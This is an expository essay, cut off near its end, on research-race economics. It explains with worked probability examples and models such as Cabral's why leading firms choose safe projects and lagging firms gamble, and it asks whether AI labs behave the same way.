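# Why firms ahead in a research race play safe and firms behind gamble, and whether AI labs do the same

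## What it means to choose how risky a research project is

In the economics of innovation, a race is a contest in which firms pursue the same kind of advance and most of the reward goes to whichever gets there first or gets furthest. Firms in a race decide both how much to spend on research and how risky that research should be. A safe project may lead to a modest, predictable improvement, while a risky one may lead to a breakthrough or to nothing. Economists have studied how competition affects this choice since the 1980s. One of their answers, borrowed from sport, is that a competitor who is ahead plays safe, while one who is behind takes chances because it has little to lose. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, set out conditions under which this holds for two rivals in a race with no fixed end. AI laboratories compete to build the most capable model, so they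 are an obvious place to look for the same behaviour.

Suppose two firms have one round of research left, and whichever is ahead at the end takes the prize. The leader is the firm ahead now, and the laggard is the firm behind. The gap is the leader's advantage, measured in points of whatever the race is about, such as a test score, months of progress or product quality.

Two numbers, the mean and the variance, describe an uncertain project well enough for this purpose. The mean is the average result the firm would get if it could run the project many times. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from the mean, so it measures how widely they scatter. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to use because it is in the same points as the gap. A safe project has a small variance and a risky project has a large one. "Risky" does not mean "bad" here, since a risky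 project can have a higher mean than a safe one. Choosing it in that case needs no special explanation, so the interesting case is a risky project with a lower mean.

### One round, two projects

Suppose the laggard trails by 10 points, and its gain on the leader (its own progress in the round minus the leader's) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The laggard can choose between two projects.

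With the safe project, the gain has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The laggard needs a gain of more than 10 points to overtake, which is two standard deviations above the mean. Only 2.3% of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that point.

With the risky project, the gain has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 15, so on average the laggard falls slightly further behind. To overtake, it needs a result 12 points above the mean. That is only 0.8 of a standard deviation, so the chance of overtaking is 21.2%. The risky project lowers the laggard's average progress by two points but makes it nine times as likely to win.

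The formula behind both figures is short. Write g for the gap, μ for the mean of the laggard's gain, σ for its standard deviation, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then:

chance that the laggard overtakes = Φ((μ − g) / σ)

The safe project gives Φ(−10/5), or Φ(−2), and the risky one gives Φ(−12/15), or Φ(−0.8). The top of the fraction is negative because the laggard's average result is still a defeat. Dividing a negative number by a larger σ brings it closer to zero, and closer to zero means a better chance. The same two projects look quite different at other gaps:

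| Gap | Chance of overtaking, safe project (mean 0, standard deviation 5) | Chance of overtaking, risky project (mean −2, standard deviation 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| 1 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| 20 | 0.003% | 7.1% |

A firm that trails by less than 1 point has a better chance of overtaking with the safe project, because the risky project's lower average result hurts its chances more than the wider spread of outcomes helps. When the gap is larger than that, the risky project gives the better chance. Its advantage is greatest at a gap of about 8 points, where it raises the chance of overtaking by about 20 percentage points. The advantage shrinks at larger gaps because a firm that is far enough behind will probably lose whichever project it chooses.

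A laggard facing a gap of 10 should prefer a project with a standard deviation of 15 to the safe project as long as the riskier project's mean is better than −20. At a mean of −20, the riskier project would on average triple the gap, yet it is about as good for the laggard as the safe project, which would on average leave the gap unchanged. This extreme result depends on there being no later round in which the damage would matter.

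The leader's sums run the other way. Let μ and σ now describe the leader's gain on the laggard:

chance that the leader stays ahead = Φ((g + μ) / σ)

A leader that is 10 points ahead stays ahead with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, if it chooses a safe project with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If it chooses a risky project with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, the probability falls to Φ(0.67), or 74.8%. The projects have the same mean, so the drop of 23 percentage points comes entirely from the larger spread. The risky project would be the better choice only if the leader expected it to add more than 20 points to the lead.

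Each firm's research adds to the spread of the difference in their progress. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, treat the two sides' luck as independent, so the variances add. If the leader's progress has a standard deviation of 3 and the laggard's has one of 4, the difference has a standard deviation of 5, because the variances of 9 and 16 sum to 25. They prove that more total variance lowers the leader's chance of winning and raises the laggard's, whichever of them adds the variance.

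The two firms do not have equal control over how much the difference between them varies, though. If the laggard in the example raises the standard deviation of its own progress from 4 to about 14.7, the standard deviation of the difference reaches 15. If the leader then removed all uncertainty from its own research, the laggard's chance would fall only from 21.2% to 20.7%. Playing safe therefore does not protect a leader much against a rival who gambles. Copying the rival's line of research might, because the two firms' results would then rise and fall together. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) builds a model of longer races around this strategy.

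### What the reward has to look like

Risk affects a firm's chance of winning only if the firms differ in position or in the mean of their projects. If g and μ are both zero, the formula gives Φ(0), which is one half for any σ, because a wider spread makes a large lead and a large deficit more likely by the same amount.

That neutrality is specific to two rivals and a fixed prize. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* covers contests with many entrants and finds that a riskier performance helps when fewer than half of the entrants win, while a safer one helps when more than half do. With two level rivals and one prize, exactly half win, so neither choice has an advantage. If a third level rival enters, fewer than half win, and all three have a reason to gamble.

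The size of the prize can matter too. In the model in Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), the winner's reward is the value of its own result, so a better invention earns more. They compare a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5 with one whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Both have a mean of 4.5. If one firm switches to the wider project while its rival keeps the narrower one, each still wins half the time. But the firm that switched tends to win with better results, so its expected reward rises from 2.33 to 2.61, while its rival's falls from 2.33 to 2.28. Level firms can therefore have a reason to take risks that doesn't depend on whether they are ahead or behind, and evidence about laggards has to allow for it.

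The arithmetic of the one-round race also assumes a winner-take-all contest, where only first place earns anything. Dasgupta and Maskin think this is roughly right for research, because of patents and because the first firm to market tends to collect most of the profit. But they call it an idealisation, since inferior inventions do earn something, though disproportionately little. At the opposite extreme, a firm's reward is proportional to its position, so every point gained or lost is worth the same. The laggard's expected reward then depends only on its mean position. The safe project leaves that mean unchanged, while the risky one lowers it by two points, and no amount of spread makes up for the loss.

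Ice hockey is a real case in which the reward determines whether a gamble is worth taking. A team that trails late in a game can replace its goaltender with a sixth attacker, which is called pulling the goalie. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) estimated the odds from a season of the National Hockey League. At full strength, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. With one goalie off, the team with six attackers has a 1.97% chance and its opponent, shooting at an empty net, has a 4.30% chance. The trailing team therefore loses a net 2.3 goals or so for every hundred such stretches of play, and Asness and Brown write that if goal difference were what counted, "no one should ever pull a goalie". But league standings depend on results, so a team that loses by two goals is no worse off than a team that loses by one. Under that reward, they find that a team one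 goal down should pull its goalie with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left.

Most research races fall between the two extremes. Suppose first place is worth W to the laggard and each point of progress is worth k whether or not the firm wins. In the example, at a gap of 10, switching to the risky project raises the chance of winning W by 18.9 percentage points and lowers expected progress by two points. The gamble is worthwhile if W is more than about 10.6 times k. A second-place firm with a healthy business selling a slightly inferior product may well value first place at less than that, and should then choose projects as if it were not in a race.

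### Spending is a separate decision

Much of the older theory of patent races concerns how hard firms try. Cabral reviews models of whether leaders extend their lead, starting with Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 work, and notes that in all of them a firm's strategy is some measure of effort. In his own model, players have a fixed budget and choose "not the amount of resources to spend but how to allocate" it.

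Spending more money sensibly raises μ, while the choice of project for a given budget also sets σ. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a costlier project has a higher chance of beating any given level of quality, and a riskier one has the same mean but a wider spread of results on both sides.

The distinction between risk and effort matters because the leader and the laggard have opposite interests in risk but need not differ in effort. In Kräkel and Sliwka's model, where both firms face the same costs of effort, they work equally hard however large the gap. For example, if outcomes follow a bell curve with equal average progress, a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, one extra point of average progress raises either firm's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points. The leader therefore has as much reason to work for that point as the laggard does.

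Some economists studied risk early on, but they mostly asked whether competition makes research riskier than society would want, a question about the market as a whole. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the answer depends on how lopsided the distribution of results is. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, concluded that when invention times are distributed symmetrically, a winner-takes-all patent race is never safer than the social ideal and may be riskier. Dasgupta and Maskin also found a bias towards excessive risk in a large class of cases, but they modelled two identical firms, so neither was ahead.

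In newer models, competitors choose both effort and risk. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) show in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that giving the whole prize to the winner then maximizes expected effort for a wide variety of cost functions. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets each player choose any distribution of results at a cost, and finds that for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make output both higher on average and riskier. Steep rewards can therefore raise both spending and risk for every competitor, so a lagging firm's heavy spending on an unusual project does not by itself show that it is gambling because it is behind.

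### Outcome risk and hazard

The variance in the formula measures outcome risk, which is uncertainty about how much progress a project will bring to the firm that runs it. It does not measure hazard, the chance that a technology harms people, including people outside the firm. In everyday speech, a "risky" technology is a hazardous one.

Outcome risk and hazard have different causes, so a firm can take on one without the other. Outcome risk comes from not knowing whether an approach will work. A company that stakes its budget on an untried design for a battery or an AI model may end up with nothing, and its own investors and staff would bear that loss. Hazard depends on what the technology does once people use it and how careful its makers were. A manufacturer that scales up a proven process can forecast its progress closely and still make a dangerous product, which may be more dangerous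 because it works as planned.

A firm that skips three months of safety testing can be fairly sure of releasing its product about three months sooner. In the model, this raises the firm's average progress and leaves the spread of possible outcomes much the same. Extra average progress is worth the same to leader and laggard, so the model's reason for laggards to choose risky projects gives them no special reason to cut corners on safety. Any argument that they will do so anyway needs a different basis, most plausibly that they have less to lose. An accident can bring lawsuits, a recall or a ban, and a firm with a valuable lead has more to fear from those than a firm that expects to lose the race. This may be right, but it is a claim about hazard and needs its own evidence.

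### A prediction that could fail

Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, advise contestants to maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one, though an intermediate level is sometimes best for positions in between. Models of ongoing races produce a similar pattern, which Cabral and Anderson derive in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* for patient players who are sufficiently far ahead or behind.

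The prediction is that when most of the reward goes to first place, firms that are behind choose projects with a wider spread of results than leaders do, and accept lower average progress in exchange. This difference should grow as the gap between the firms widens from zero. There should be no difference between two level rivals competing for a fixed prize, or where reward is proportional to progress.

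Several findings would count against this. Laggards and leaders might choose equally risky projects when the laggard could still catch up. Leaders might gamble while laggards play safe. Or laggards might choose unusual projects only when those projects also have a better average outcome, for instance because they can't afford the usual approach. A laggard in that position is doing the best research it can with the money it has, and would make the same choice if nobody were ahead of it.

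A fair test needs every project that firms tried, including the failures, and the size of the gap when they chose. A famous win by a firm that was behind is weak evidence, because failed gambles leave fewer records. In the worked example, the two projects are equally good at a gap of 1 point, and at 20 points the laggard will very probably lose with either. The test should therefore focus on gaps in between, which are large enough to matter but small enough that the risky project could plausibly close them.

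## Models of races in which competitors choose their risk

In a one-round race, a laggard can ignore how far behind a failed gamble would leave it, because the race is then over. Most research races continue, so a firm that loses ground this year starts next year further behind, and a firm that gains ground has a lead to protect. It is therefore less obvious that leaders in these races will play safe and laggards will gamble.

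*A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) models a contest in which two players move many times before a fixed end. They control how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not which way it tends to go. One player wants the gap to be positive at the end, and the other wants it to be negative.

Cabral studied races that have no last day. According to *Recent research*, a list of his papers, he turned one working paper, *Football, Sailing, and R&D*, into two articles. The 2003 article is about how much variance competitors choose. The other, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, a 2000 working paper published in a journal in 2002, is about whether they follow the same line of research. He and Anderson developed the question of variance further in a 2007 article.

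### Why a lead is worth less than it earns

Let z be a firm's lead over its rival, which is negative if the firm is behind. Each year the firm earns a payoff π(z), which rises with its lead but only up to a limit, since no firm can win more than the whole market. The lead changes at random and is as likely to rise as to fall whatever the firms do, but each firm affects how much it moves by choosing a project that adds either a little variance or a lot.

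The firm's value function, v(z), is the present value of its expected earnings from its current position, discounted at rate r. It has the same scale as π, so a firm certain to earn 0.6 a year forever has a v of 0.6.

Over a short time dt, the firm collects its payoff and then finds itself in a slightly different position:

v(z) = r·π(z)·dt + (1 − r·dt) × (average of v after the move)

That average depends on how v curves. Suppose the lead rises or falls by a small amount h with equal chances. If v is a straight line, the gain from moving up equals the loss from moving down, and the average is just v(z). If v flattens as the lead grows (a concave curve), the loss is bigger than the gain and the average is below v(z). If v steepens (a convex curve), the average is above it. The second derivative, v″, measures this curvature. It is negative for a concave curve and positive for a convex one,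 and the average differs from v(z) by ½h²·v″. For a lead with a variance of σ² per year, the difference over the time dt is ½σ²·v″·dt. Putting this into the equation and dropping the terms that are too small to matter leaves:

r·v = r·π + ½σ²·v″

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) solves a related race in the same way, by turning each firm's value equation into a second-order differential equation.

The equation is easier to interpret as ½σ²·v″ = r·(v − π). The curvature of v has the same sign as v − π, the difference between what a position is worth and what it earns today. A firm far ahead already earns close to the most it ever can, and as Cabral puts it, "things can only get worse". Its position is therefore worth less than it currently earns, and its value function is concave. A firm far behind earns close to the least it ever can and has some chance of doing better, so its position is worth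 more than it currently earns, and its value function is convex.

σ² appears in the equation only as a multiplier of v″. The firm therefore chooses the project with the most variance where v is convex and the one with the least where v is concave.

### A worked race

Suppose the firm ahead earns 1 a year, the other earns 0, and r is 0.1. Safe and risky projects make the same average progress, but a safe project adds 1 a year to the variance of the gap and a risky one adds 4. The firms' luck is independent, so the total variance added each year is 2 if both play safe, 5 if one gambles, and 8 if both do.

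The laggard earns nothing, which reduces the equation to r·v = ½σ²·v″. The solution that fades to nothing at very large gaps is:

value of the laggard's position = ½ · e^(−k·g), where k = √(2r/σ²)

Here g is the gap, as before, and the ½ is there because level firms have equal prospects. The value of k is 0.316 if neither firm ever gambles and 0.2 if whichever firm is behind gambles.

| Gap | Laggard's position if nobody ever gambles | Laggard's position if whoever is behind gambles |
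|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.409 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

At a gap of 5, gambling raises the value of the laggard's position from 0.103 to 0.184. The two firms' payoffs always sum to 1, so the value of the leader's position falls from 0.897 to 0.816. As in the one-round race, the difference is largest at medium gaps (here, about 4 points) and shrinks when the laggard has almost no chance of catching up.

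The laggard gains from gambling because it can expect to draw level sooner. At a gap of 5, its chance of drawing level within five years is 11% if both firms play safe and 32% if it gambles. Once level, the two firms are equally likely to finish ahead. If the race had a fixed end after five years, as in McNamara's contest, the laggard's chance of winning would therefore be half as large, about 6% if both play safe and 16% if it gambles.

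The leader has no reason to gamble. At a gap of 5, moving one point further ahead would raise the value of its position by 0.033, while slipping back one point would lower it by 0.041. The laggard would gain 0.041 by closing the gap by one point and lose 0.033 by falling one point further behind. If the laggard overtakes the leader, the firms swap projects, because the new leader has something to protect and the new laggard has little to lose.

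A firm gains by gambling when behind even if its rival never does. If one firm gambles when behind and the other always plays safe, the first firm's position is worth 0.613 when the two are level and 0.225 when it trails by 5. A level position is worth 0.5 if neither firm ever gambles, and also if both gamble when behind, because the advantage then cancels out.

The laggard would also give up some average progress for more variance. The extra 3 units of variance add ½ × 3 × v″ to the right-hand side of its equation, and losing m points of progress a year subtracts m times the slope of v. For a laggard playing safe, v″ is 0.316 times the slope, so the risky project is better as long as it reduces average progress by less than about 0.47 points a year. If the race ended after one year, with the same gap of 5 and the same projects, the limit from the one-round formula would be about 2.9 points.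 The limit is much lower in a continuing race because lost ground carries over into later years.

The leader would turn down a risky project that was better on average by less than about 0.24 points a year. A leader that passes up promising but uncertain research is therefore not necessarily complacent or badly managed.

### How far the result extends

The worked race uses one particular payoff. Cabral's 2003 paper gives sufficient conditions for leaders to play safe and laggards to gamble in a race of separate periods, where firms choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. Cabral and Anderson let time run continuously and allow any continuous, bounded payoff that rises with the lead. They prove that an equilibrium exists in which each firm's choice depends only on the current gap, and patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind.

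Proving that an equilibrium exists took some work. In his 2000 paper, Cabral says that for more complicated kinds of movement he could describe what an equilibrium would look like but could not prove that one exists. Liu also warns that existence becomes delicate once players control the variance.

Patience matters because a firm that cares only about the present has a value function almost identical to its current payoff, which can have any number of bumps. If a large group of customers will switch to the leader once it is 20 points ahead, an impatient leader that is 19 points ahead gambles, because it has a lot to gain from one more point and little to lose from one fewer. A patient firm cares about all the positions it may pass through over the years, so a single bump makes little difference to it. Being close to the most it can earn still matters to a patient leader.

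When neither firm is far ahead, the theory can predict that both gamble, so that a dominant firm emerges quickly. Cabral and Anderson give a simple condition for this. By the equation, both value functions must be convex at once, so each firm's position must be worth more than it currently earns. That is impossible in the worked race, because the payoffs always sum to 1 and so do the values. It can happen if close rivals together earn less than a clear leader and a clear laggard do together. For two very patient firms that are exactly level, the condition is that each earns less than the average of what a runaway leader and a hopeless laggard would earn.

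In a price war, for example, two close rivals might undercut each other and earn only 0.2 each until one of them is 2 points ahead. From then on the leader earns 1 and the laggard 0. With the same projects and discount rate as before, being level is worth 0.43, over twice what a level firm earns. Both firms gamble until the gap reaches 2 points, and then the leader switches to safe projects. It takes half a year on average for one firm to get 2 points ahead, compared with two years if both played safe. If close rivals instead shared the market and earned 0.6 each, being level would be worth less than a level firm earned, and both would play safe.

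Anyone testing the theory therefore needs to know what firms earn when they are close, as well as how far apart they are. The model predicts that a firm slightly ahead will take big risks in a price war, and that one slightly behind will take none in a profitable duopoly.

### A race with two stages

The curvature argument relies on a race with no end and a ceiling on what firms can earn. An older model reaches a similar conclusion about laggards in a race that ends. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (Park, 1987) analyses two firms with different potential to innovate that must complete two stages of research. The follower is more likely than the leader to choose a risky path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

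A made-up example shows why timing can lead a follower to gamble. Suppose the leader will finish in one year. The follower has one path that takes exactly two years and another that is equally likely to take six months or three and a half years. Both take two years on average, but the predictable path always loses and the unpredictable one wins half the time. Finishing in three and a half years is no worse for the follower than finishing in two, because it loses either way.

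In Park's model, the leader invests more than the follower, and both compete harder in the later stage. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise finds that the leader in a two-stage patent race does more research, though its firms cannot choose their risk. The follower in Park's equilibrium gambles while spending less than the leader. A laggard's low spending therefore does not show that it has stopped trying to win, and research budgets alone would not reveal its gamble.

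### Following the leader or taking another path

In these models a firm makes the gap more or less uncertain by choosing how uncertain its own research is. In Cabral's 2000 paper, a firm does this instead by copying or avoiding its rival's line of research. Two firms climb a ladder of quality. Each has a fixed research budget and chooses between two paths, a and b, in every period. Firms on the same path either both succeed or both fail, while firms on different paths succeed or fail independently. Cabral gives the example of two laboratories choosing which ceramic to try in search of a better superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. If a ceramic either works or doesn't, laboratories that try the same one get the same result.

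Suppose path a succeeds with probability 0.5 and path b with probability 0.4. If both firms take the same path, the gap between them never changes. If the leader takes a and the laggard takes b, the laggard gains a step when it succeeds and the leader fails, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. It loses a step when it fails and the leader succeeds, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. By taking a different path, the laggard therefore falls behind by a further tenth of a step per period on average.

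It may still do so. Suppose the laggard's position is worth 0.5 when the firms are level and halves with each step it falls behind, so that it is worth 0.25 at one step, 0.125 at two and 0.0625 at three. (These are the exact equilibrium values if whoever is ahead earns 1, level firms earn 0.5 each, and a payoff loses about 4% of its value for every period the firm has to wait.) A laggard two steps behind gains 0.125 by climbing a step and loses 0.0625 by slipping one. If it takes path b while the leader takes a, its expected net gain is 0.2 × 0.125 − 0.3 × 0.0625, or about 0.006. On path a it would stay two steps behind and gain nothing.

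The laggard's gain is the leader's loss, so the leader would rather copy the laggard, even if that means moving to the worse path. But if the leader moves to b, the laggard can switch to a and be alone on the better path. The laggard then catches up with probability 0.3 and falls back with probability 0.2, a net gain of 0.025. The leader would want to follow it to a, and the laggard would then want to move away again. Cabral compares this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In the only stable outcome, both firms choose their paths at random. If the two paths are equally good, each firm chooses each path half the time.

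### Why the leader pulls away

When path a is better than path b, the firms no longer choose between them with even odds. The laggard gains four times as much from being alone on a (0.025) as from being alone on b (0.006), so in equilibrium the leader has to take a four times as often as b, or 80% of the time. The leader loses four times as much when it is alone on b as when it is alone on a, so it is willing to try b only if the laggard is rarely on a. In equilibrium the laggard takes a only 20% of the time.

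The firms end up on different paths in about two periods out of three, and the leader is usually on the better one. In any period, the gap widens with probability 0.20 and narrows with probability 0.14. The lead therefore grows by 0.06 steps per period on average, a pattern called increasing dominance.

The laggard's choice still makes sense. The value of its position rises by about 0.005 per period on average even as the gap grows, because the steps it gains are worth twice as much as the steps it loses. Over many such races, the leaders would get further ahead on average, but a few laggards would catch up, which they would not have done by staying on the leader's path.

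Increasing dominance, in which the leader pulls further ahead, was already well known. Liu lists it as one of the two main outcomes in the literature on patent races. In the other, a slight lead makes the rival give up at once. The usual explanation for increasing dominance is the efficiency effect. A market with one dominant firm often yields more total profit than a market with two equal ones, so the leader works harder because it has more to gain from extending its lead than the laggard has from catching up. Cabral deliberately rules this out by keeping total payoffs constant and budgets fixed. In his model the leader pulls away only because the laggard has to avoid the leader's path, which is usually the better one.

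A growing gap between two firms is therefore weak evidence about either firm's effort or competence, because a firm that is behind will tend to fall further behind even when it makes the best choices available to it.

### When the gap stops growing

Cabral proves increasing dominance for leaders that are already far ahead and for paths that are nearly equally promising. He extends the result to gaps of any size in two special cases. In one, the firms are very patient and being ahead always earns more than half of the total payoff. In the other, the firms are very impatient and each additional step ahead adds less to the payoff than the one before. He notes that the result can fail outside these limits.

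This result can fail when path a is much better than path b. Suppose b succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. A laggard on b with the leader on a would catch up a step with probability 0.1 and fall back one with probability 0.4. Falling back is now four times as likely as catching up, so the laggard prefers b only if a step gained is worth more than four times a step lost. With b at 0.4, a ratio of one and a half was enough. Suppose the laggard earns 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 per period when it is one, two and three steps behind. When it is two steps behind, a step gained is worth only twice as much as a step lost, so it follows the leader onto path a. The leader has no reason to leave a, and the gap stays the same.

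A laggard will copy the leader only if it has something to lose. If it earns nothing at its current distance behind the leader, copying means earning nothing forever, so even a poor alternative is worth trying. A second-place firm with decent sales is therefore more likely to copy the leader than a firm that is about to lose its last customers.

The pattern can also reverse if the firms are impatient and the payoff rises faster the further ahead a firm gets. Suppose level firms earn 0.5 each, a leader one step ahead earns 0.55 and a leader two steps ahead earns 0.7. A leader one step ahead gains 0.15 from another step and loses only 0.05 if the laggard draws level, so it wants the gap to change, while the laggard wants it to stay the same. The leader therefore avoids its rival's path. As a result, it is more often on the worse path, and the gap tends to shrink.

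Some of Cabral's other assumptions matter less. Firms can have more than two paths to choose from, and the leader then favours the better ones and the laggard the worse ones. Two firms on the same path don't have to get identical results, as long as their results are more alike than they would be on different paths. But this similarity has to be equally strong on every path. If results on b were more alike than results on a, a leader seeking safety might prefer b, and the laggard could end up on a, the better path, and catch up on average.

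A bigger limitation is that Cabral has both firms choose at the same time, and in matching pennies, seeing the other player's coin first is a great advantage. He conjectures that a leader who could see the laggard's choice before choosing would pull away faster, and that the advantage would work the other way if the laggard could see the leader's choice first. The model also has only two firms, which Cabral thinks matters a good deal, since a leader with several rivals can't copy all of them at once.

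### Unusual research for other reasons

Laggards may also choose unusual projects because the usual ones have come to require too much work. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, models a race based on this idea and also uses superconductors as his example. In the mid-1980s most specialists expected organic compounds to give the next increase in the temperature at which materials superconduct. Bednorz and Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, instead tried a class of metal oxides called perovskites and found one that superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and the longer the field worked on them, the more the two would have had to learn to catch up.

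Firms in Andrews's model choose between a standard method and a "crazy" one. The standard method is more likely to succeed for a given effort, but it costs a follower more the further behind it is, because the follower has more knowledge and equipment to acquire. The crazy method costs the same at any gap because it doesn't use the leader's knowledge. One success with either method puts the follower in front. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method and sticks with it until it succeeds.

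This looks much like Cabral's laggard on path b, but it doesn't result from the curvature of the value function or from avoiding sharing the leader's luck. A follower in Andrews's model would go back to the standard method if it could use it as cheaply as the leader, whereas Cabral's laggard avoids the path the leader is likely to take even though both paths cost the same. Cabral's leader also wants to follow the laggard onto its odd path, which Andrews's leader has no reason to do.

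## When theory predicts something else

Cabral's races have two firms, and neither can leave or decide how hard to work. Real competitors can give up or ease off, and many of them have a lot of rivals. These differences can change who gambles, and in some cases the leader takes the riskier project.

### When the laggard can quit

Liu adds a fixed yearly cost of staying in the race, and a firm that stops paying cannot return. The firm ahead finishes the race at a random moment and takes the whole prize. A safe project moves a firm forward at a steady, certain pace. A risky project's results vary widely and may be better or worse on average than the safe one's.

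A laggard that stays in this race always gambles, even when the gamble is a poor one. If both firms played safe, the gap would never change, and the laggard would pay every year to stay in a race it was certain to lose. So it gambles until the gap reaches a threshold, then drops out.

The leader's choice depends on the risky project's average return. If that return is no better than the safe project's, the leader always plays safe. If it is high enough, both firms take the risky project at any gap, simply because it is a good investment. In between, the risky project is better on average, but not by enough to justify risking a narrow lead, so the leader plays safe while the gap is small and gambles when the laggard is close to quitting.

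Liu's equations give the thresholds for any particular race. Suppose the prize is 100, staying in costs 5 a year, the leader needs five years on average to finish, and the discount rate is 0.05. The safe project brings 1 point of progress a year, and the risky project's yearly results have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Average yearly progress with the risky project | Gap at which the laggard quits | Leader's choice |
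|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.2 | safe |
| 0 | 3.2 | safe |
| 1 | 4.1 | safe |
| 1.2 | 4.9 | safe up to a gap of 3.2, then risky |
| 1.5 or more | 5.8 | risky |

In the first row, the gamble sets a firm back two points a year on average, but the laggard still gambles until it trails by 2.2 points.

The leader's gamble in the fourth row is a form of pre-emption, an attempt to make its rival give up. A leader's value function is concave, so extra variance lowers its expected value by an amount that depends on how sharply the function curves. When the laggard is about to quit, the leader's position is worth almost as much as a certain win, and the curve is nearly straight. The variance then does almost no harm, while the extra 0.2 points a year help to make the rival quit. At this stage of the race, the leader takes more risk as its lead grows, which is the opposite of the usual prediction.

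The laggard holds out longer when the prize is large compared with the running cost. Doubling the prize in the third row raises the threshold from 4.1 to 5.9. Doubling the standard deviation has a larger effect, doubling the threshold, because a wide spread is the laggard's only means of catching up. A quicker finish makes the prize more valuable relative to the yearly cost, but it also leaves less time to catch up. The laggard quits at 3.0 points if the leader needs ten years on average to finish, at 4.4 if it needs two years, and at 3.3 if it needs four months.

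As the spread of the risky project's outcomes shrinks towards zero, so does the lead needed to make the laggard leave. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that the slightest lead can be enough even when luck decides who makes the discovery. In their model, a firm's chance of success grows with its research experience, and the prize is too small for two firms to pursue it to the end. A firm that starts a day early always has a day's more experience. If both carried on, the early firm would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does, and it would never stop after that. The rival can foresee this, so it leaves at the start, although its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the early firm's.

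The firm that is behind has a reason to stay in the race if it can become the favourite. This can happen when research has two stages, because the firm behind may complete the first stage sooner. It can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress after a delay, because the follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Fudenberg and colleagues find that nearly level firms then compete hard, and that one drops out if the other gets far enough ahead.

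Exit makes the theory harder to test, because a firm that has left the race no longer chooses projects. A sample of trailing firms still in the race leaves out the ones that were furthest behind, and a firm that moves to another market may look cautious when it has given up.

### When effort is a choice too

Competitors often choose how hard to work and how much risk to take at the same time. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials, a contest that a British railway company held in 1829 to find the best locomotive. One entry, the horse-powered Cycloped, was fairly predictable. Another, Novelty, had an untried design that could have been exceptionally powerful or failed badly. Rocket, a steam engine that combined several recent innovations, won.

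When luck mostly decides a contest, an extra hour of work rarely changes the result, so everyone works less. Jacober and Santos-Pinto's *Less Risk, More Effort* summarises a 2002 model by Hvide in which two equal competitors take as much risk as they can and do as little work as they can. The extra risk gives neither a better chance of winning, but it saves both of them effort, so rivals can have a reason to gamble even when neither is behind.

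Jacober and Santos-Pinto let two competitors of different ability choose between a safe and a risky approach and then choose their effort. The difference in ability works like a head start. When it is small, both gamble to save effort. When it is larger, the favourite plays safe and the underdog gambles, as in the basic theory. When it is very large, both play safe, because a gamble would make the contest closer and both would have to work harder, which is not worthwhile for an underdog with almost no chance of winning.

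If the two approaches have variances of 4 and 16, the formulas imply that the favourite switches to the safe approach once it leads by about 1 point. That lead is small next to the standard deviations of 2 and 4, so in this example the basic prediction holds for all but the narrowest leads.

A competitor that is overconfident enough thinks it is the favourite and plays safe to protect an advantage it does not have. If two equal rivals both make this mistake, both play safe. They may also work harder than realistic rivals would, because effort matters more when the result depends less on luck. Competitors respond to the gap they believe exists, so a laggard whose managers think they are ahead will choose safe projects. An outsider who knows the true gap could mistake this for evidence against the theory.

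Hvide's result is hard to reconcile with industries that combine heavy research spending with large gambles. In a 2022 draft, Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a limit on losses. A gamble that nearly always gains a little but has an average gain of zero must occasionally lose a lot. If losses have no limit, a competitor can use such a gamble to make up for doing no work. If output cannot fall below zero, a competitor can lose only what its own effort has produced, so it has to work in order to gamble.

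With this limit, the effect of gambling on effort depends on the number of competitors. If the cost of effort is its square and the prize is worth 1, the chance to gamble lowers average effort from 0.67 to 0.50 with two competitors, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.22 with ten. This shows that high spending and high risk can go together when nobody is behind, though the model cannot show whether a leader or a laggard gambles more, because all its competitors are equal.

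### When there are more than two competitors

The leader in a two-way contest is always more likely to win than to lose, but with three or more competitors the leader can be more likely to lose, because any of the others may get lucky.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, modelled this with equally skilled investment funds that compete for a single prize at the end of the year. Each fund chooses how much risk to take in the first period, then chooses again for the second after seeing the interim ranking. Taking more risk doesn't change a fund's average return, and the amount of risk is capped.

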